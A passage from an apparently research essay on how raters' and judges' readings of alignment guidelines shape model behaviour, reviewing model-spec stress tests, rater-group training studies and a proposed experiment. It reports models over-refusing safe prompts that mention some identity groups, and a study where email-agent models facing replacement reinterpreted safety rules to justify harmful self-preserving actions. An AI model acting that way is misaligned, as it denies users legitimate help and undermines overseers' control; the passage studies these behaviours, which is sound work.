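The harmlessness data clearly taught the models to refuse, but some of the responses counted as refusals were probably failures to understand the question. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models often apologised for not understanding. The models may have learned this from the 44.5% of preferred responses in which a model had failed, especially as the first stage of training rewarded direct imitation.

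Refusal rates also differed between groups. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness data. Filtering reduced refusals for nearly all the identity terms tested, which supports the auditors' explanation that the models had learned to associate some groups with harm.

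Many crowdworkers thought that racism was harmful, so they wrote racist prompts, and the models learned to refuse prompts with similar words, including ones that only mentioned African Americans. Probably no crowdworker thought such mentions were harmful, so looking for a rater whose reading matched this behaviour would have been futile. The audit has no comparison dataset with a written definition of harm, so we don't know how much a definition would have helped. Even with an excellent one, crowdworkers might still have written racist prompts, and the models might have learned the same association.

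### Putting a detailed specification under pressure

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, studied a much more detailed guideline, OpenAI's Model Spec as it stood in April 2025. (This is a different team from those behind *Diverging Preferences* and *Chasing the Tail*.) They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values, and then versions slanted towards one or the other. In one request, a user who presents to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

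Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it) and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, the standard deviation when half the models score 1 and half score 4. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged in over 70,000.

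Zhang and colleagues asked three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. An answer failed if the majority verdict was non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The researchers argue that when five very different answers all fail, the specification is probably at fault, because a clear specification would have allowed at least one of the answers.

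That may be right about those scenarios. But the same figure means that at least one answer passed in about 90% of the most divisive scenarios, so in most of them a model could comply. Results from three samples of 1,000 scenarios also suggest another explanation for the increase:

| Sample | At least one of the five failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
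| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Of the scenarios in which at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6%, 5.9% and 6.2% respectively. So failure by all five became more common mostly because failure in general did. Some requests may be harder, and a hard request could produce both varied answers and more failures even if the specification were perfectly clear.

In the remaining 17.9% of the last sample, OpenAI's models gave very different answers, and the judges accepted all of them. For example, when a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The Spec left that choice open, so the models could diverge without anyone misreading it.

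### Three judges, one specification

The failure rates also depend on how the judges read the Spec. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.42. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of the most divisive scenarios in which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

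Claude was the strictest judge overall, but different cutoffs explain only part of its disagreement with o3. If the two models had ranked the answers identically and used different cutoffs, they would have disagreed on 12.6% of them. They disagreed on 32.5%, because o3 also flagged nearly a fifth of the answers that Claude passed. Inconsistency may explain some of this, since the models in Clifford and colleagues' study repeated their own votes only about 80% of the time.

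In other cases, the judges' written reasoning shows a difference in interpretation. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 rated the answer compliant because everything in it was accurate, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out two well-established theories. The judges disagreed about whether an omission can make an answer non-factual, not about what the parent had requested.

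Judges can also disagree because two principles conflict. A user asked a model to turn a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved the refusal, citing a principle that lets the assistant push back against requests that run counter to the user's interests. Claude objected, citing a principle that lets users transform their own material. OpenAI could settle the curriculum case by defining "factual" more fully, but in the Holocaust case the judges could agree on the meaning of every word in both principles and still need a rule for which one takes priority. The researchers designed their scenarios to create conflicts between values, so the study probably contains more such cases than ordinary use would.

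### From the specification to the models

In a post about the study on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic suggests that when a specification leaves a conflict between principles unresolved, training sends mixed signals, and models could learn to handle the conflict differently. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models and did not trace any answer to the labels or rewards that produced it.

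The same pattern could have other causes, because the 12 models came from four companies with different data, training methods and guidelines. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency, but they acknowledge that pretraining data could be responsible. OpenAI's five models are a better comparison because they share a specification, though they differ in size and in how much they reason before answering. One difference between two Claude models came largely from outside their training on values. Claude 4 Opus refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology, and the researchers attribute such refusals to a separate safety classifier that Anthropic had attached to it.

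Models can agree with each other even when the specification is unclear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. They failed the compliance check because the Spec tells models to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. But the Spec also values factual accuracy, so one could reasonably side with the models. The study doesn't include OpenAI's own view of what it meant, so "failing the specification" means failing it as three language models read it. One of those three, o3, was also one of the models under test.

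### Whether alignment narrows a model's concepts

Training could also reduce the number of readings a model expresses. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked for this effect with two tasks from earlier research on people: choosing colours for words and judging which animals or politicians are most alike. They compared five pairs of small models. In each pair, only one model had alignment training, which used preferences from people or, more often, from AI. To simulate a population, they questioned each model many times, making its output more random or giving it personas with different ages, jobs and home towns.

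People's colour choices differ more from other people's than from their own second attempts. This difference measured 15.82 for people, and no model scored as high. Alignment lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, so it seems to explain only a small part of their distance from people. On the similarity task, alignment lowered the estimated probability that a simulated population had more than one concept of a word by about 0.08. For people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. On both tasks, aligned Gemma models were sometimes more diverse than their unaligned versions.

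The simulated individuals disagreed with one another at least as often as people do, but their answers rarely fell into groups with distinct concepts. Most of the variation seems to have been noise. Putting an unrelated or scrambled sentence before the question increased diversity more than a persona did.

Murthy and colleagues interpret these results as a possible drawback of alignment. Reinforcement learning concentrates a policy on high-scoring responses whatever the guideline, which alone might reduce variety. The results don't show that one reading of a guideline displaced the others, because the training presumably had little to do with finches or the colour of fame. The models had only seven billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who wants to know where 40 contractors would disagree shouldn't assume that one model playing 40 personas will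 disagree in the same places.

### The closest experiments so far

To learn whether different readings change behaviour, researchers need to train a model on each reading. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They gave 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany the same written definitions, including one of toxicity as language that shows rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on particular groups. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender. The researchers then trained separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, and repeated this with seven base models.

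Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on the ratings of liberals and of White participants scored nearly five points higher for emotional awareness than their counterparts. These are modest effects. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between women and men. (How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered too. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity more than majority voting did, though a vote also leaves fewer ratings to train on.)

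Even these modest effects may be partly due to chance. Each participant rated five responses drawn at random, so women and men rated different sets. All seven base models learned from the same two sets, so their consistent results don't rule out that the women's set happened to be more instructive. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which compares different panels of raters, similarly notes that changing the panel changes the training examples, which can make one model's updates larger than another's even when both train for the same number of steps.

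The scores also depended on how GPT-4o mini, which assigned them, interpreted emotional awareness. Conservatives had rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberals had, yet the models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. If GPT-4o mini's idea of emotional awareness is closer to the liberals', a model that had faithfully learned the conservatives' idea would score lower. We also can't tell whether the groups understood the definitions differently or had different values. Raters within a group didn't share one reading either, since their agreement on toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.33 to 0.44.

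Li and colleagues, whose cheese experiment changed the reasons given for a fixed set of preferences, also trained models on three specifications containing the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They then tested the models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by doing harm. Some models trained on only the rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify the harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

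In these cases a distorted reading accompanied the bad behaviour, but it may have been an excuse for something the model would have done anyway. The reading was also the trained model's own; the experiment did not vary raters' readings, which shape a policy before it applies a rule.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes only how raters read a guideline and then measures the trained policy. One could be built from a single guideline, for example "choose the better response, and give avoiding harm more weight than being helpful". The same raters would judge the same pairs of responses four times, a few weeks apart and in random order:

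| Condition | Instruction to raters | What a change from the first condition would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | Count only physical injury as harm | – |
| Repeat | Count only physical injury as harm | Inconsistency |
| Broad reading | Count humiliation as harm too | A difference in reading |
| Different priority | Count only physical injury, but give helpfulness more weight | A difference in values |

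Assigning the readings matters because it lets raters apply a definition they don't personally accept. Using the same pairs throughout avoids the problem that affected the comparison of women and men.

The researchers would train several reward models on each set of labels, and a policy on each reward model, using the same starting model and prompts. They need several because Eisenstein and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can make reward models prefer different responses. They should also compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model. Suppose the policies from the two narrow conditions mock users in 2.0% and 2.4% of responses, and the results vary little between seeds. If the policies from the broad condition do so in 0.3%, the change in reading has affected the policy's behaviour. If they do so in 1.9%, it probably hasn't, even if many labels changed.

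The people who evaluate the policies should answer concrete questions, such as "Does this response mock the user?", because asking them whether a response is harmful would introduce another reading of "harmful". The test prompts should include some on which the two readings agree, some on which they differ, and some unlike anything in the training data, where a difference that hardly affected the labels could have a larger effect on the policies' responses.

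Real raters seldom divide cleanly into two groups, so the researchers should also train on mixtures, with perhaps 10% or 30% of the labels from the broad reading. They could then gradually make the two readings more alike, for example by counting humiliation only when other people witness it. Variance gives us reason to expect tiny mismatches everywhere, and this step would show how large a mismatch has to be before it changes what a policy writes.

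Assigning readings to raters can't show how often they would differ in this way on their own, so another group would apply the guideline with "harmful" left undefined and afterwards say whether it covers hurt feelings, damaged reputations and so on. Their answers would show which of the artificial mixtures most resembles a real pool of raters.

A cheaper first version of the experiment could use a model judge and instruct it to read "harmful" narrowly in one run and broadly in another, as He and colleagues did. This would show whether a difference in the judge's reading can carry through the reward model to the policy. The effect might differ in size with human raters, who would follow the assigned reading less uniformly and make different mistakes.
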